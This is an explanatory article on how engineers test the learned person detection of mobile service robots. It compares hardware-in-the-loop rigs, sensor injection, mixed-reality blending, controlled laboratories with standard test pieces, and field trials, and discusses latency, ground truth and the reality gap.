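# Testing the learned perception of mobile service robots: hardware-in-the-loop rigs, laboratories and real environments

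## Service robots, learned perception and the kinds of test

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, in private or professional use, such as cleaning floors or giving visitors directions. Mobile service robots drive among people who have had no training and often no warning, so they have to detect people and obstacles to avoid hitting anyone. Manufacturers increasingly use software trained on data, known as learned perception, for this detection. Engineers test the software before a robot starts work, in settings that range from pure computer simulation to public squares, and specialists disagree about how closely the tests must match the robot's real surroundings.

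### From sensor reading to stop command

Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, take the definition above from the international standard ISO 8373. Over three years they evaluated three service robots in German public places. One is a sweeping machine that cleans a pedestrian underpass at Ulm main station in lanes parallel to the wall. It turns on the spot at the end of each lane, which can leave a passage only about 60 cm wide between robot and wall.

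A certified laser scanner on the front of the sweeper guards against collisions. It sends out a beam and times the reflection to measure the distance in each direction. If something is too close, the robot stops. This system does not distinguish a person from a suitcase, and does not need to do so to stop the robot.

Learned perception adds a step. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a self-driving car into sensing, perception, planning and control, and the same division fits a robot. A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network, trained on many images in which people were marked by hand, returns boxes with labels such as "person". Other software works out where that person is relative to the robot's route, and the control software then brakes or steers. This lets the robot treat a person differently from a suitcase.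 For example, the Kelo AD, a disinfection robot whose development Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger followed in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, switches off its ultraviolet lamps when its cameras detect somebody nearby. A fault at any point in the chain can lead to the same injury, so a tester has to state whether the system under test is the network alone, the network with its camera, or the whole robot.

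### Why learned perception is hard to test

Testers of conventional software choose inputs from the specification and compare the outputs with what it prescribes, but a person detector has no such specification. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, ask "what defines a human?" and conclude that the training data have to serve as the specification. They were building a detector to stop a robot arm when a worker came close. An engineer can specify how fast workers walk, but not every coat, posture and armful of boxes. Ortega and colleagues found that the Kelo engineers ran more variants of their tests in the field than their written procedures included.

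The errors also depend on the scene. Kurzidem and colleagues tested their detector on 2,520 video frames containing 7,532 labelled people, a set that includes many difficult cases, and it missed 1,897 of them, about a quarter. They traced the safety-critical misses to people half hidden behind something they carried, people in unusual poses such as bending to tie a shoe, and people whose clothing changed their outline, such as a fire-protection suit. The miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the choice of scenes, and it would have been much lower on a set full of upright, unobstructed workers.

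The same pattern undermines the obvious remedy of checking more than one frame. Kurzidem and colleagues' target was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If a single frame misses a person with probability 0.2518, and the system fails only when *n* frames in a row miss, the probability of failure is 0.2518ⁿ, which drops below 10⁻⁵ at *n* = 9. They add that this holds only if the misses are statistically independent. The misses are not independent, because a worker who is kneeling in the first frame is almost certainly still kneeling in the ninth, a fraction of a second later. The calculation also understates the risk because it compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour, and an hour of video contains thousands of such groups.

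If the developers add pictures of kneeling workers and retrain, parameters shift throughout the network, and the new version may find the kneeling worker but miss somebody the old one found. For practical purposes it is a new system, and the old test results are no longer reliable evidence of how it performs. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies on self-driving cars, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that changes to driving software in general can require new evidence. Even an excellent test may come too late for the next version if it takes a month to arrange.

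### Safety functions and ordinary perception

Only some detection errors endanger people. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Such a function must reach a stated reliability. One common scale, the Performance Level in the ISO 13849-1 standard, expresses how often a dangerous failure may occur. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

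The park robot in the German evaluation, made by the firm Angsa, collects cigarette butts and bottle caps from lawns and has both a depth camera and a bumper. The camera lets it avoid people, but only the bumper belongs to a safety function. If the camera misses somebody, the robot makes contact at about 0.3 metres per second and the bumper stops it. Memmesheimer and colleagues therefore drove the robot into force-measuring devices to see how hard it would strike a leg. They also tested the camera with test pieces, which are standard objects that stand in for a person or an obstacle, including shapes for a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and a thin chrome tube for the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot detected the objects in most trials but missed the grill leg in at least one. That miss is a defect of ordinary perception because the bumper protects people, but it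 would be a failure of the safety function if the manufacturer removed the bumper and relied on the camera.

Most mobile robots use two-dimensional laser scanners for the protective role, according to an announcement on All About Industries by Sonair, which sells a competing ultrasonic sensor. But a component counts as protective because of its job, whatever its technology. On the Kelo AD, a neural network has that job, since nothing else in its described design turns off the lamps when a person approaches. European law provides for such cases. From 20 January 2027, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the machinery law.

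### Operational design domain, ground truth and repeatability

A test result should come with a statement of the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. Engineers use the term operational design domain for the places, light, people and speeds in which a system is meant to work. Tang and colleagues describe it as a restriction that designers impose on a driving system from the start. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote theirs as a list of entries with limits and assumptions. One entry sets the maximum walking speed of workers on the site at 1.6 metres per second. A railway underpass would need a higher limit, because people there run for trains. The domain can also change during development, because developers have to add any unlisted condition to which a detector turns out to be sensitive.

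Scoring requires ground truth, facts about the scene that the tester knows independently of the robot. At the park trial in Munich, the evaluators put out 23 pieces of litter, and the robot collected 16 of them in a 41-minute run. Its log for that run recorded 219 pieces. Much of the difference was litter already lying on the lawn, and some was rotten leaves that the software had classed as cigarette butts. The log indicates the workload but cannot yield a miss rate, because nobody knows how much litter was there in total. Laboratories can provide more detailed ground truth than a count. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used four infrared cameras to track a small model car and the obstacles on its track a hundred times a second.

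Repeatability means that a second run under the same conditions gives the same result within a known spread, so a result outside that spread points to a change in the system. At the public trials, Memmesheimer and colleagues could record the weather, noise, network quality and number of visitors, but could not control them. They also kept no systematic record of the exact software versions, an omission that also limits repetition but was easier to avoid. Simulators are usually more repeatable, although some give different outcomes on identical runs. A repeatable test can still be unrealistic. For example, a simulator can return the same wrong result on every run.

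### The kinds of test

The simplest test runs the network alone on stored images and counts its errors. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, call this model-level testing and point out that it omits the effect of each decision on what the camera records next. In a moving machine, this feedback can make small errors accumulate or cancel. Tests that include it are called closed-loop tests. All the kinds of test below can run as closed loops, and they appear roughly in order of how much of the physical world they include.

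| Kind of test | Real | Simulated or copied |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The robot's software | Body, sensors, place and people |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Some hardware: the computer, a sensor or the whole robot | The world around it, and any part of the robot not on the rig |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole machine and its movement | The sensor input |
| Mixed-reality test | The machine, its movement, its sensors and the room | Selected objects, blended into the sensor readings |
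| Test in a physical replica | The machine, its movement, its sensors and solid objects | The place, and often the people |
| Field test | Everything, apart from any props the testers bring | Nothing |

Software-in-the-loop testing needs no robot. Hardware-in-the-loop testing includes physical parts, and the rig has to supply them with the simulated world, either as data or by presenting something to the sensor itself. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is a special form of hardware-in-the-loop testing. In the model-car experiments, the infrared cameras tracked the real car, the simulator moved a virtual car to the same position and rendered what its camera would record there, and the driving software steered the real car using those images. For the mixed-reality version, Lambertenghi and colleagues kept the real camera image and added only a virtual obstacle. For the depth sensor, they used the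 shorter of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, so that a virtual box hid the real wall behind it.

A replica is a copy of a real place, built for testing. Before the park robot went to Munich, Memmesheimer and colleagues ran it in Stuttgart on 56 square metres of synthetic lawn laid over concrete. A replica can also be a scan that supplies the scenery for a simulation. A field test takes place where the robot is meant to work, or in a similar place that wasn't built for testing. It doesn't have to involve the complete robot. The Kelo engineers tested the person detection by itself in real surroundings, with the robot standing still.

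These names are used less consistently than the table suggests. Stocco and colleagues use "hardware-in-the-loop" for driving a physical car on a road or track with no simulated world, which most engineers would call a track test or a field test. In the model-car study, the "real-world" tracks were on the floors of indoor rooms, one of them a robotics laboratory six metres square. The German evaluators describe the second phase of their programme as evaluation in the laboratory, although for the sweeping robot it took place in a closed-off part of the Ulm underpass itself. The labels alone are therefore misleading, as Lambertenghi and colleagues also concluded in their mapping study. For every experiment, they recorded separately whether the scenario, the other road users, the perception, the localisation, the actuation and the computer were real or simulated.

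### What closeness to reality consists of

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a test and how it behaves in the world. Engineers gain false confidence from a test that is easier than reality, and they look for faults the robot does not have when the test itself causes failures.

The gap has several sources. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and treats human behaviour as a particular difficulty for simulation. For service robots, five dimensions cover most of what testers argue about:

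- **Sensor input:** whether the readings come from the robot's own sensors, pointed at physical things.
- **Motion:** whether a real body with real wheels brakes, slips and shakes on a real floor.
- **Place:** whether layout, surfaces, light and clutter are those of the intended site.
- **People:** whether real people are present, and whether they behave as they would if nobody had briefed them.
- **Duration:** whether the robot runs for minutes, or for long enough that batteries drain, lenses get dirty and rare events turn up.

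Unlike the first four, duration has no counterpart in the published lists and comes from practice. The Kelo engineers ran endurance tests, in which the robot works continuously under load, as part of a campaign of about ten months.

A test can closely resemble real use in one respect and differ greatly from it in another. The closed-off underpass in Ulm had the right floor and walls and the real scanner, but the only people in it were two whom the testers had placed there, and the cleaning run lasted five minutes. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing combines real motion with rendered images. The Kelo tests of person detection used real cameras in real surroundings, but all took place in one room, in natural light, with a single person who stayed in one spot in nearly every test. In their use of people, these tests were less like a busy hospital corridor than a good laboratory test with a dozen volunteers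 would be.

For a given system under test and kind of fault, evidence can help determine which of the five dimensions must be real for a result to hold outside the laboratory, and which the laboratory can simplify. The general question of how close the laboratory should be to the real environment is therefore too broad to settle.

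## How a hardware-in-the-loop test of perception works

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the rig must synchronize the robot's physical parts with the simulated world many times a second. How engineers connect the two determines which perception faults the test can reveal.

### One cycle of the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a cleaning robot might drive across an empty hall while its software receives images of a busy concourse. The model-car experiments used this arrangement. Lambertenghi and colleagues timed each part of it, so their figures appear repeatedly below. One cycle of the test has six steps.

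1. Infrared cameras around the hall measure the robot's pose, which means its position and heading, from reflective markers on its body.
2. The simulator moves a virtual robot to the same pose and moves the virtual people on by the time that has passed.
3. The simulator calculates what the robot's sensors would record from there, and the rig delivers the result to the robot's software.
4. The perception software converts this input into people, objects and free space.
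5. The planning software chooses a path, and the control software sends commands to the motors.
6. The robot moves on the real floor, and the infrared cameras measure its new pose.

The cameras in the model-car rig measured a known distance of 240 mm with a mean error of 0.4 mm, so tracking errors hardly affected the images.

If the detector misses a virtual person four metres away, the robot drives on. The person appears larger in the next image, and the detector may then find them. Whether the robot stops in time depends on its speed, its brakes and how many more images the detector receives before contact.

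A hardware-in-the-loop test has to finish every step on time, because a real robot keeps moving while its network calculates. A pure simulation can pause the virtual world until a slow network finishes. The time limit restricts how detailed the virtual world can be in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Marc Haselhoff, who manages test systems at the simulation company IPG Automotive, says in AutoSens' *Interview with Marc Haselhoff* that photorealism and real-time performance compete for the same graphics hardware.

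Some rigs leave out the physical motion, usually replacing steps 1 and 6 with a mathematical model of how the machine moves. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes one for a drone that lands on a visual marker. The flight controller and the small on-board computer were real, but the camera images came from emulated sensors. The developers could check whether the landing software ran fast enough on the drone's own computer. They also found differences between the simulated and physical sensor output and used them to adjust the detector. Meeting the real-time demands of fast manoeuvres remained a major difficulty.

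### Pointing the real sensor at a simulated scene

Engineers carry out step 3 in three ways, which differ in where the simulated data enter the sensing chain. In a camera, light passes through a lens onto an image sensor, a chip that turns the light into raw numbers. A control circuit sets the exposure, a processor corrects colour and noise, and a cable carries the image to the computer that runs the network.

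A screen in front of the camera puts the simulated scene at the start of this chain, so everything from the lens onwards works as normal. *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025) describes such a bench for spacecraft cameras. It uses a real camera because sensor noise and distortion are difficult to model accurately. A tiny OLED display, whose pixels emit their own light, shows a rendered space scene, and two lenses on a motorised rail magnify the picture until it fills the camera's view. The rendering corrects for the distortion these lenses add, and a grid of dots is used to check the correction.

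Space is mostly black, which suits an OLED display, but a station concourse with sunlit windows is harder to show. Haselhoff gives several reasons. A display reproduces only part of the contrast range of real sunlight. Its pixels take time to change, so a moving object can leave a ghost, and the detector may report one object as several. The display and camera are usually not synchronized, so a single camera frame can contain misaligned strips of two or three displayed images. A wide-angle camera also needs a large display, and a high-resolution camera may pick up the display's individual pixels. Haselhoff's company sells the competing method, direct injection, so this is partly a sales argument. But Haselhoff also says that filming a display "works surprisingly well" for many functional tests, which check whether a function responds at all.

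Lighting is another limit of showing a camera pictures on a screen. According to *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), these pictures behave like light-emitting objects such as traffic lights, so the surrounding light may have less effect on them. To test how a detector performs on a person lit from behind, the tester therefore has to render the backlight in the picture, because a lamp in the laboratory will not produce it.

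Distance sensors need other equipment, because a depth camera or a laser scanner (lidar) would measure the distance to the screen and not to the person on it. For radar, engineers use a target simulator, which receives the radar's waves, alters them and sends them back, so that the radar detects an object that is not there. A longer delay makes the object appear further away, and a shift in frequency makes it appear to move. For *TWICE Dataset*, Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues (2023) mounted a car radar at one end of an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and put the simulator's antennas at the other end.

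The same method is much harder to apply to lidar, because the equipment would have to detect each laser pulse and send one back after the right delay, which is about 67 nanoseconds for an object ten metres away. The lidar on Novicki Neto and colleagues' car measures 128 by 1,024 points ten times a second, or about 1.3 million points every second. Their laboratory rig had no lidar. Few published studies stimulate any kind of sensor. Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping of driving research found 179 studies that tried to reduce the reality gap. Only three of these put a stimulated camera in the loop, one a stimulated lidar and one a stimulated radar, while 28 tested a real vehicle on the road with simulated input.

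### Feeding simulated data to the computer

The rig can also bypass the sensor and send simulated readings straight to the computer, which is called injection. *VizFlyt* (2025) describes a drone that flies inside a net while an external system tracks its pose. A computer renders the camera images for that pose from a three-dimensional model of a real place, which the developers built from photographs. The drone still uses its own motion sensor. The flight software runs on a small embedded computer on a table, so it has to meet the time limits of a real flight. If the software misses a virtual wall, the drone flies through empty air and is not damaged.

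Injection is also the easy way to include lidar and sonar, since their output is little more than a list of distances. But the test leaves out everything before the injection point. A scratched lens, a loose cable or condensation on the glass cannot cause a failure unless somebody thought to add it to the simulation.

The injection point determines how much of the camera the test skips. If the rig injects a finished image, it skips the whole camera. If it injects raw data, it replaces the lens and the image sensor but still uses the later processing. Haselhoff prefers raw data for tests of performance, because the injected brightness values can cover the full range that a sensor receives in sunlight. The rig also has to imitate the part it replaces. In a car, the vision computer measures the brightness of each image to adjust the exposure of the next, and it checks status data hidden in the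 image to confirm that the camera is working. NI, which makes test equipment, explains in *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* that an injection system has to reproduce these responses in real time or the vision computer may switch to its failsafe mode.

Many service robots have simpler cameras and would accept any image, which makes injection easier but also makes it easier to leave out effects of the real camera. For example, when a robot drives from a dark corridor into a sunlit foyer, its camera may deliver washed-out frames until the exposure settles. If the simulator renders every frame with perfect exposure, the detector is never tested on the frames where it is most likely to miss a person.

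Injected data can bypass the perception being tested. The rig in *E2E-Fly* (2026), another drone project, can supply colour, depth or semantic images. In a semantic image, every pixel is labelled with the kind of object it belongs to. Semantic images are useful for testing flight control, but they can't test whether a robot recognises people, because the labels already identify them.

### Blending simulated objects into real readings

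For the camera in a mixed-reality test, the simulator supplies a colour *S* for each pixel and a value *α* between 0 and 1 that states how opaque the virtual object is there. If *R* is the colour that the real camera recorded, the blended colour is

*B* = *αS* + (1 − *α*)*R*.

The value of *α* is 1 inside a virtual box, where the box replaces the background, and 0 outside it, where the real image remains. At the edge, an *α* of 0.5 mixes the two equally.

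The rule for lidar and depth cameras, which keeps the nearer distance at each point, is

*D* = min(*D*<sub>real</sub>, *D*<sub>simulated</sub>).

A real pillar at 1.2 m therefore correctly hides a virtual person behind it at 1.8 m. Engineers have to remove missing readings first, because many depth sensors report a distance of zero when no light returns, and zero would always count as the nearest surface.

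The camera formula contains no such comparison. In the form Lambertenghi and colleagues used, the virtual object is always on top, so a virtual person who should be behind the pillar would appear in front of it. The camera and lidar data would then be inconsistent. This hardly matters in a nearly empty room, but in a furnished replica of a hospital ward the rig would need the distance to every real object so that it could set *α* to 0 wherever a real object is closer than the virtual one.

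Blending also tests the real sensor only on the background, not on the object that the detector has to find. The real lens and image sensor record the wall, the floor and the light, and blending adds the virtual person afterwards. The sensor's noise and blur therefore do not affect the person, who also casts no shadow on the real floor unless the simulator renders one.

| How the rig produces the input | Parts of the sensing chain in use | Parts skipped |
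|---|---|---|
| Camera films a screen | Lens, image sensor, exposure control, image processing, cable | True depth, full contrast, the effect of room light on objects |
| Radar faces a target simulator | Antenna, receiver, signal processing | Stray echoes from a real room |
| Injection of raw camera data | Image processing after the image sensor | Lens and image sensor |
| Injection of finished images or distances | Nothing before the perception software | The whole sensor |
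| Blending | The whole sensor, for the real background | The sensor's response to the virtual object |

### The LE.IA Immersion bench

The French Laboratory for Metrology and Testing, LNE, combines filming and injection in a bench called LE.IA Immersion, which it describes as a hardware-in-the-loop platform. LNE inaugurated it on 14 May 2024. In DirectIndustry's *France’s Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024), Stéphane Jourdain, who heads LNE's testing division for medical environments, said it cost around one and a half million, presumably euros, compared with a million or more for conventional vibration-testing equipment.

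The robot stands in the middle of a projection that covers 300 degrees around it. According to LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023*, the screen is six metres across and four metres high, and its conical shape avoids the image faults that right-angled corners would cause. An adjustable conveyor belt keeps the robot in the centre while it drives. Instruments on the belt and a motion-capture system measure the robot's movements, according to *LE.IA Immersion* by agrifoodTEF, a European network of test facilities for farming and food technology. The simulator moves the robot's digital twin in the same way and updates the projection, while loudspeakers add the sounds of the simulated place. LNE can show hospitals, retirement homes, fields and vineyards, with people walking about and changing weather. The bench takes robots of up to two tonnes and three square metres.

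Ordinary cameras film the projection. The simulator injects the data for lidar, sonar, satellite positioning and 3D cameras, according to agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI performance based on mixed testing environments*. This division is necessary because the screen is about three metres from the centre of the bench in every direction, and a lidar there would measure that distance even if the projection showed a corridor thirty metres long. A robot that combines camera and lidar therefore receives images through the air and lidar data through a cable, and the operators have to synchronise the two.

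The size of the projection also limits its sharpness. The camera that Novicki Neto and colleagues used has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, or 32 per degree. A 300-degree projection would need about 9,600 pixels across to match that. A coarser picture can still work for testing detection of people near the robot, who fill much of the image, but it is less suitable for testing how far away the detector can find a child.

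LNE's main argument for its LE.IA Immersion bench is that the robot runs on its own hardware, so its real computing power and battery life affect the result. On the LE.IA Simulation platform, LNE evaluates only the algorithm of a modelled robot and cannot account for the time the robot needs to process data. This is a strong reason to use the bench for a robot with a small on-board computer.

When a robot speeds up on the conveyor belt, its wheels turn faster but its body stays in place, so its accelerometer registers almost nothing. Software that compares the wheel and accelerometer readings would find a contradiction unless the simulator replaces those readings too. LNE describes the bench's benefits but gives no figures for how closely detection on the projection matches detection in the real place.

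### Delay in the loop

Any robot acts on information that is slightly old, and a rig makes it older. The model-car experiments supply typical figures. The camera delivered a frame every 50 ms, the simulator needed 12.5 ms to render an image, the tracking system updated every 10 ms, and the driving network took about 15 ms to turn an image into a command, a calculation known as inference. The sum is

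50 + 12.5 + 10 + 15 = 87.5 ms.

In that time, a robot travels 2.6 cm at 0.3 metres per second, the speed at which the park robot in Munich made contact with obstacles, and 8.8 cm at 1 metre per second.

The sum is a cautious estimate for a loop in which each step waits for the one before. The 50 ms and the 10 ms are intervals between updates, and an event at a random moment waits half an interval on average, so the average total is 57.5 ms. However, the sum leaves out the time needed to send data and for the motors to react. In the model-car rig, the camera sent images of about 800 kilobytes over a wireless link with a nominal speed of 867 megabits per second, which adds at least 7 ms whenever the real camera is in use.

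The rig's tracking and rendering together add 22.5 ms of delay that a robot in a real corridor would not have. The delays from the robot's camera and network occur in both settings.

| Closing speed | Distance in the whole 87.5 ms | Distance in the 22.5 ms that the rig adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 2.6 cm | 0.7 cm |
| 1 m/s | 8.8 cm | 2.3 cm |
| 2.6 m/s (robot at 1 m/s, person approaching at 1.6 m/s) | 22.8 cm | 5.9 cm |

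For a slow robot that stops half a metre from people, an error of a few centimetres is tolerable, and it makes the test conservative because the robot reacts later. Turning causes a bigger problem. A robot that rotates at 45 degrees per second turns about one degree in 22.5 ms. If the rig injects the whole image, the whole scene lags by that degree, as it would with a slightly slower camera. In a blended image, only the virtual person lags. During the turn, a virtual person four metres away slides about 7 cm sideways across the real floor and then slides back. No real person moves this way, and tracking software may mistake the movement for a step.

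The other two terms depend on the robot. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the network on a desktop workstation in every kind of test, including the real drives, to keep the comparison fair. A small on-board computer could be much slower. If it needed 100 ms, the total would rise to 172.5 ms, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 17 cm in that time. A test of a finished product should therefore run the network on the product's own computer. The frame rate can matter even more. *From Code to Road* (2026) reports that the delay on a vehicle-in-the-loop test bench for cars depended strongly on how many camera frames per second the detection software processed. The software handled five, so frames were 200 ms apart, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 20 cm between them.

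### What filming and injection do to the scores

A rig that runs on time can still change what the network recognises. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 photographs from a standard collection and filmed the prints in a dark room under five levels of light. They varied the print size and the camera's zoom, and had 12 image-recognition models name the object in each picture. With automatic exposure, average accuracy on small prints was 54% without zoom and 61% with it. On larger prints it was 86% without zoom and 88% with it. The photographs and models were the same in all four cases, so print size and zoom alone account for the difference of 34 percentage points between the lowest and highest accuracy.

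Their second finding is more troubling for anyone who uses a rig to choose between two products. An existing benchmark of filmed prints had shown a clear advantage for Lens, a method that picks the camera's exposure to suit the recognition model. On that benchmark's versions of the 20 pictures, Lens reached 49% and automatic exposure 28%. In all four of Yuan and colleagues' own set-ups, automatic exposure came out slightly ahead, by between 0.6 and 1.6 points, and a small test with four physical objects showed the same trend. A screen or a print can therefore handicap one system more than another and change their ranking. The sample was small and the prints were motionless, so the figures do not carry over to a person walking across a screen, but the ranking could be unreliable there too.

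Filming a monitor can reduce performance just as much. *Beyond the Screen* reports that the performance of deepfake detectors fell by up to 33.1 percentage points when researchers filmed the videos from a monitor with a smartphone. The paper attributes the loss to moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when the pixel grid of a display interferes with that of the camera. This is close to a worst case because deepfake detectors often depend on faint traces in the pixels, which moiré easily covers. A person detector can also use the outline of a body and should lose less.

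Injected images can produce the opposite error. In *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems*, Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues (2026) compared a real camera with the standard camera model in the driving simulator CARLA. They photographed standardised test charts, built an exact digital copy of a driving scene, and ran a detector on images of a pedestrian dummy at distances from 5 to 100 metres. The detector was more confident on the standard simulated images than on the real ones. Matching the simulated camera's contrast and brightness response to the real camera's reduced this overconfidence. Service robots usually need to find people at the near end of that range, where the dummy is large in the image and the difference may well be smaller. Still, a manufacturer that relied on the standard model would probably overestimate its detector's performance.

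Good rendering can bring results on rendered images close to those in reality. *FalconGym* (2025) reports that a drone's learned perception, which estimated its position from camera images, had an average error of 27.3 cm in real flights and 26 cm on rendered images. A controller with access to the true position flew the drone in that comparison, so perception errors could not build up from one image to the next. A system can also do worse on injected images than on real ones. The model car's camera-driven software, for example, failed on injected images of a course that it completed in reality.

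None of these studies compares a filmed screen, an injected image and the real scene using the same person detector. The paired recordings in the TWICE dataset would allow this comparison. Novicki Neto and colleagues recorded 135 runs on a test track in Ingolstadt, in daylight, darkness, artificial rain and snow, and then reproduced them in the laboratory as 154 runs. The 19 extra runs arose because they simulated each run with a towed cyclist dummy twice, with and without the towing car. They used the same models of camera and radar as on the track, and produced the camera images both by filming a high-resolution display and by injecting them through a cable. The injected images had no distortion, but the filmed ones had so much that the team had to recalibrate the camera.

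A tester can run one detector on all three versions of a scene and divide the loss in detection performance into two parts. The difference between the track and the injected images comes from the rendering and the missing camera optics, and the difference between the injected and the filmed images comes from the display. Novicki Neto and colleagues published the recordings with the true positions of the objects, but did not compare detection scores. The recordings have limits for testing service robots. All 19 track runs with a pedestrian were filmed outdoors through a windscreen, with the car standing still and the pedestrian moving away from it. The lidar data exist only for the track. The recordings also cannot show how a robot's reactions would have changed the scene, so they can be used to measure the effect of the input on detection but not to test the rest of the loop.

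## The case for a controlled laboratory

Engineers who certify protective devices for machinery usually test them in controlled rooms, with standard objects in place of people. The argument for testing service robots the same way is that a test is good evidence only if the testers know exactly what happened and can repeat it. Here, a laboratory is any place where the testers decide whom and what the robot meets, so the closed-off part of the Ulm underpass counts as one.

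### Control over the scene

Suppose a park robot brakes too late for a child. The child's coat, the low sun, the wet grass and last week's software update are all possible causes, and the engineers cannot recreate the scene to separate them. In a laboratory they can repeat a test with the same target, position and lighting, then change one condition at a time. *Quantitative Evaluation of Angular, Range, and Reflectance Influences on Laser scanners* (Song and Harmening, 2025) uses a precision rail in this way to study how a target's angle, distance and reflectance affect four laser scanners.

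Laboratory testers also know the ground truth, because they set up the scene themselves. *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure* (2025), from ARRNet, a British network on the regulation of farm robots, lists what to record in every trial: the obstacle's type, position and movement, the time and distance at which the robot detected it, the reaction time, whether the robot stopped or steered away, the remaining clearance, and any missed or false detections. To get the same figures on a busy concourse, testers would have to reconstruct the path of every passer-by.

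A laboratory lets testers stage encounters that are too dangerous to arrange in public and too rare to wait for. To test how a robot responds when a child stands up suddenly in front of it, a tester can put a child-sized shape in its path twenty times in a morning. This repeatability is especially valuable for learned perception, because a team can run each retrained version through the same course the next day.

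### Test pieces for a public park

Memmesheimer and colleagues took this approach in the safety tests of their German evaluation. They let the park robot's camera trigger collision avoidance and put test pieces in the robot's way to find out how well the camera would detect people if a manufacturer relied on it instead of the bumper. The panel agreed that the pieces had to represent the operational design domain, have a standard form so that others could repeat the trials, and be quick to set up. Round shapes save time because they look the same from every side.

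| Test piece | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | Cylinder 53 cm high and 12 cm across, on a base 47 cm high that tapers to 4.5 cm at the floor | Molleton or denim |
| Squatting five-year-old | Cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm across | Molleton or denim |
| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm across | Molleton or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm across | Chrome |

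Molleton is a soft cloth that reflects little light. Denim reflects more, and many people in a park wear it. The pole and the grill leg represent indirect dangers. A robot that ignores a hiking pole may make the person using it fall, and one that pushes over a grill may scatter embers. A thin chrome tube is hard to detect even for a safety laser scanner, because it is a small target and reflects light like a mirror.

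The camera's failure to detect the grill leg would have been hard to find in a public park, because the panel would have needed a real barbecue in the robot's path. A laboratory also makes it easy to repeat a test, but Memmesheimer and colleagues do not report the number of trials for each piece, so the result shows a weakness without giving a miss rate.

### Collisions, stop buttons and a stair edge

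To measure collision forces, the panel drove the park robot at its target speed of 0.3 metres per second into four biofidelic instruments, which imitate how parts of the body give way under pressure. Testers use similar instruments on industrial robot arms that work beside people, and on automatic doors and gates. The panel recorded force over time and plotted peak force against estimated displacement for instruments of different stiffness. Such a curve could indicate how far the robot would press into softer and harder parts of the body.

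A simple model shows why speed matters so much. If a robot of mass *m* rolls freely at speed *v* into a spring of stiffness *k*, its energy of motion goes into the spring, and the peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*km*).

The force therefore grows in proportion to the speed. If the force at 0.3 metres per second were 60% of the permitted limit, the robot would reach the limit at 0.5 metres per second. The model is rough because a real robot's motors may keep pushing until the bumper cuts them off.

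In teleoperated mode, with a person steering by remote control, the park robot drove faster and exceeded the acceptable force, although it stayed within the limit in another mode with the same bumper. Engineers could not have measured this in public without hitting somebody, and improving the camera software would not have revealed it.

In the underpass, the sweeping robot stopped in time when the panel placed objects in front of its laser scanner. One of the objects was the black cylinder from IEC 63327, an international standard for commercial floor-cleaning machines. The robot also detected a stair edge with the scanner and stopped in front of it. Both cleaning robots stopped immediately when the panel pressed the emergency stop button. The library robot stood at its charging station throughout, so the panel saw no need for complex safety tests.

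These were only functional tests. The panel did not calculate how often the sweeping robot's protective functions would fail dangerously. It also ran no safety tests during the later public trials, because the robots had not changed.

### A bench for comparing robots

The German panel could not rank its three robots, which did different jobs in different places. Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing engineering and automation, built a mobile robot test bench partly to compare robots. The bench has several floor surfaces, ramps, thresholds and adjustable lighting, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *Test Benches*. Engineers use it to assess a robot's braking distance on each surface, its stability on slopes, how well it recognizes objects in daylight and artificial light, and how well it detects and avoids obstacles.

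The floor surface affects how early a robot has to detect somebody, because it changes the braking distance. If friction alone limits the braking, this distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the robot's speed, *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, a robot needs about 10 cm to stop on a floor with *μ* = 0.5, and about 51 cm on a slippery floor with *μ* = 0.1. A detector that finds people early enough on dry stone may therefore find them too late on wet tiles. Engineers can demonstrate this in one afternoon on a test bench with both surfaces.

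The bench came out of a publicly funded programme on assistance robots. Fraunhofer IPA's *ARAIG* describes the project's aim as making the safety and performance of service robots comparable through standardised tests. The institute also hopes to make basic skills such as perception and navigation less dependent on particular applications. That independence seems realistic for driving over a threshold but doubtful for learned perception, whose miss rate depends on the scene. Fraunhofer IPA also extends the bench for individual customers, which brings a test closer to conditions at the customer's site but makes the results harder to compare with those of other robots.

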